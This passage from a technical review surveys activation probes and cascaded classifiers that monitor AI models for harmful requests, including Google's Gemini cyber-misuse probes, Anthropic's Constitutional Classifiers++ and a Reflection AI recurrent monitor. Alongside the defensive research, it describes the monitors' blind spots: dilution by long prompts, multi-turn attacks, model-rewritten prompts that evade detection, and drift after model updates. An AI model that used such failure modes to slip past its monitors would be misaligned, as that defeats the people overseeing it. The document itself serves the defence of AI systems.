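Another remedy changes what the model computes before the probe reads it, rather than changing the training examples. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each user's message, telling the model to classify the message. The probe read the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system then removed the instruction so that it couldn't affect the answer. They tested three models on datasets they had left out of training. The instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about 0.04 compared with no instruction, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset.

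The instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", although naming the real classes improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate. In Gemma-4-12B, the instruction brought the scattered directions for malicious text from different sources closer together, and the AUROC on a source left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. In the other two models, the AUROC was already at least 0.93 without the instruction.

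This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent a harm-related concept differently in different contexts, and that an intervention that takes little compute can make the representation more uniform. It also shows that the problem varies between models. *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, by OpenAI's interpretability team, likewise found that combining a probe with a question to the model worked better than either alone.

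Probes sometimes work on broad targets. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on artificial examples of conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes generalised well to varied real data and performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with roughly a millionth of the computation. This is evidence against the view that harm probes can only learn the quirks of one dataset.

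### Google's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, at one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, including how past break-ins worked. The paper's results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

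The main engineering problem was prompt length. Suppose a probe gives each token of a 20-token harmful request a score of 10 and every harmless token a score of −1. The request on its own averages 10. If 980 tokens of harmless code surround it, the average falls to −0.78, and the probe classifies the whole prompt as harmless.

Google's selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, then averages the scores within every ten-token window, with more weight on the tokens that appear most informative. Its final score is the highest of these averages. The table compares this probe with a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judges the text directly.

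| Errors | Averaged linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The linear probe's failure on long prompts comes from averaging, so it isn't evidence that the model represents attacks weakly. Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe that took the highest value of a running average, which is useful on long texts only if harmless passages rarely score highly. This probe missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless security conversations with several turns.

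The selected probe performs very well overall, but it has more trouble separating harmful intent from a related topic. If its scores are normally distributed, its errors on short prompts imply a d′ of about 3.8 between attacks and ordinary prompts, but only 2.9 between attacks and harmless security requests. The probe also missed 42% of attacks in a test with prompts that another model had rewritten to be harder to recognise.

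Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read every prompt. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of continuing with the answer. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade, which uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest of the prompts to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

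They chose thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security requests. A company running the same probe for security professionals might reasonably choose different weights.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of Anthropic's system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system checks for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer as the model processes the request and writes its answer, so it can react even when an exchange becomes harmful only partway through.

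Each training exchange had a single label. If two exchanges opened with the same innocent paragraph and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to tokens that the probe already scored as likely to be harmful, so it could learn to give the innocent opening a low score. They also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training so that one unusual word would be less likely to raise an alarm.

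When the probe score is high, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the combined score is too high.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If both percentages use the same unit of traffic, the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it is a rough upper limit on how often the system would wrongly refuse harmless queries.

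An earlier system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate text classifiers without probes. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The new system has 3.5% of the computing overhead of the version immediately before it. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B to show why probes save so much. A linear probe on every layer of that model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

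People paid to defeat the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the previous version. Nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how cleanly the model represents harm. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which suggests it partly responded to the topic.

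The probe also worked best with all layers and got worse as the researchers removed them. Information about harm may be spread across layers, but the probe could also improve simply by combining many noisy readings of the same signal.

### Separating requests from answers

Neither company's published results show how well its probe separates a harmful request from a harmless reply to it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, designed a monitor at Reflection AI to make this distinction. They divided conversations with AI agents into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. They trained the monitor on about a million labelled chunks, in which a refusal counted as harmless even if it followed a harmful request.

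The monitor is a small recurrent network that updates a summary of the conversation at every token. It has about 350,000 parameters and separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in the test set. Kimi K3, a language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful chunks by reading the text.

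The comparison favours the probe, because the same process labelled its training data and the test data. On short, isolated requests from another benchmark, the language models outperformed the probe at low false-positive rates. Still, the results show that a probe can learn to flag a harmful request without flagging the refusal that follows. When Alfano and colleagues trained the same type of probe with only one label per conversation, it became better at detecting harm in a conversation but worse at locating it.

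The monitor can hold back each token until its score is ready. With 64 users at once, it reduced the system's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's hardware and by 0.6% when it had an extra processor.

The recurrent probe kept improving as its training data grew to a million chunks, but Cunningham and colleagues found no benefit from training their linear probe on more than about a quarter of their data. The targets and datasets differ, but a linear probe may also be too simple to benefit from the extra examples.

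### Which design choices help with a diffuse concept

All three production-oriented systems divide harm into narrow categories, which is the design choice that most directly helps monitoring. If the direction for harm varies between fraud, violence and cyberattacks, a separate monitor for cyberattacks has less variation to cover. Narrow policies also make labels more consistent. Alfano and colleagues expect each new category to need its own policy, training data and tests, so a monitor that works for cyber misuse can't be assumed to work for other harms.

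Narrowing can also make a concept more concrete. A nerve agent is a physical substance, and its name is a useful clue even if the model has no clear representation of harm. OpenAI uses this in a different two-stage system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. The first stage only checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second stage, which takes more compute, determines whether anything in it is harmful. The success of monitors like these is therefore weak evidence that models represent "harm" itself cleanly.

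Using several detectors helps if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. Karne found almost no benefit from pairing general-purpose monitors. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, flagging a request when either monitor in a pair flagged it never worked better than using the best single monitor. Those monitors shared a sensitivity to wording, so they often missed the same requests, and detectors that miss the same requests can't make up for a diffuse concept even if their designs differ.

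A cascade compensates for a weak signal in another way, by letting the probe use a much lower threshold. For normally distributed scores, the difference is large:

| Share of harmless cases the probe flags | Bad cases flagged with d′ of 3 | Bad cases flagged with d′ of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05%, acting alone | 39% | 4% |
| 5.5%, with a second check | 92% | 46% |

The stronger classifier can then remove most of the false alarms, which are inevitable when harmful requests are rare. But it only checks the cases that the probe flags. With a d′ of 1.5, as in the earlier example of four unrelated directions, the probe would miss more than half of the harmful requests.

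Setting thresholds on real traffic helps avoid a wrong cut-off, though it doesn't make the concept easier to detect. Alfano and colleagues' thresholds flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in their main test but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, so a rate measured on one kind of traffic can be wrong by a factor of about ten for another.

A threshold can also become outdated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the activations of one version of a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 38–68% after they were moved to retrained versions of the same models.
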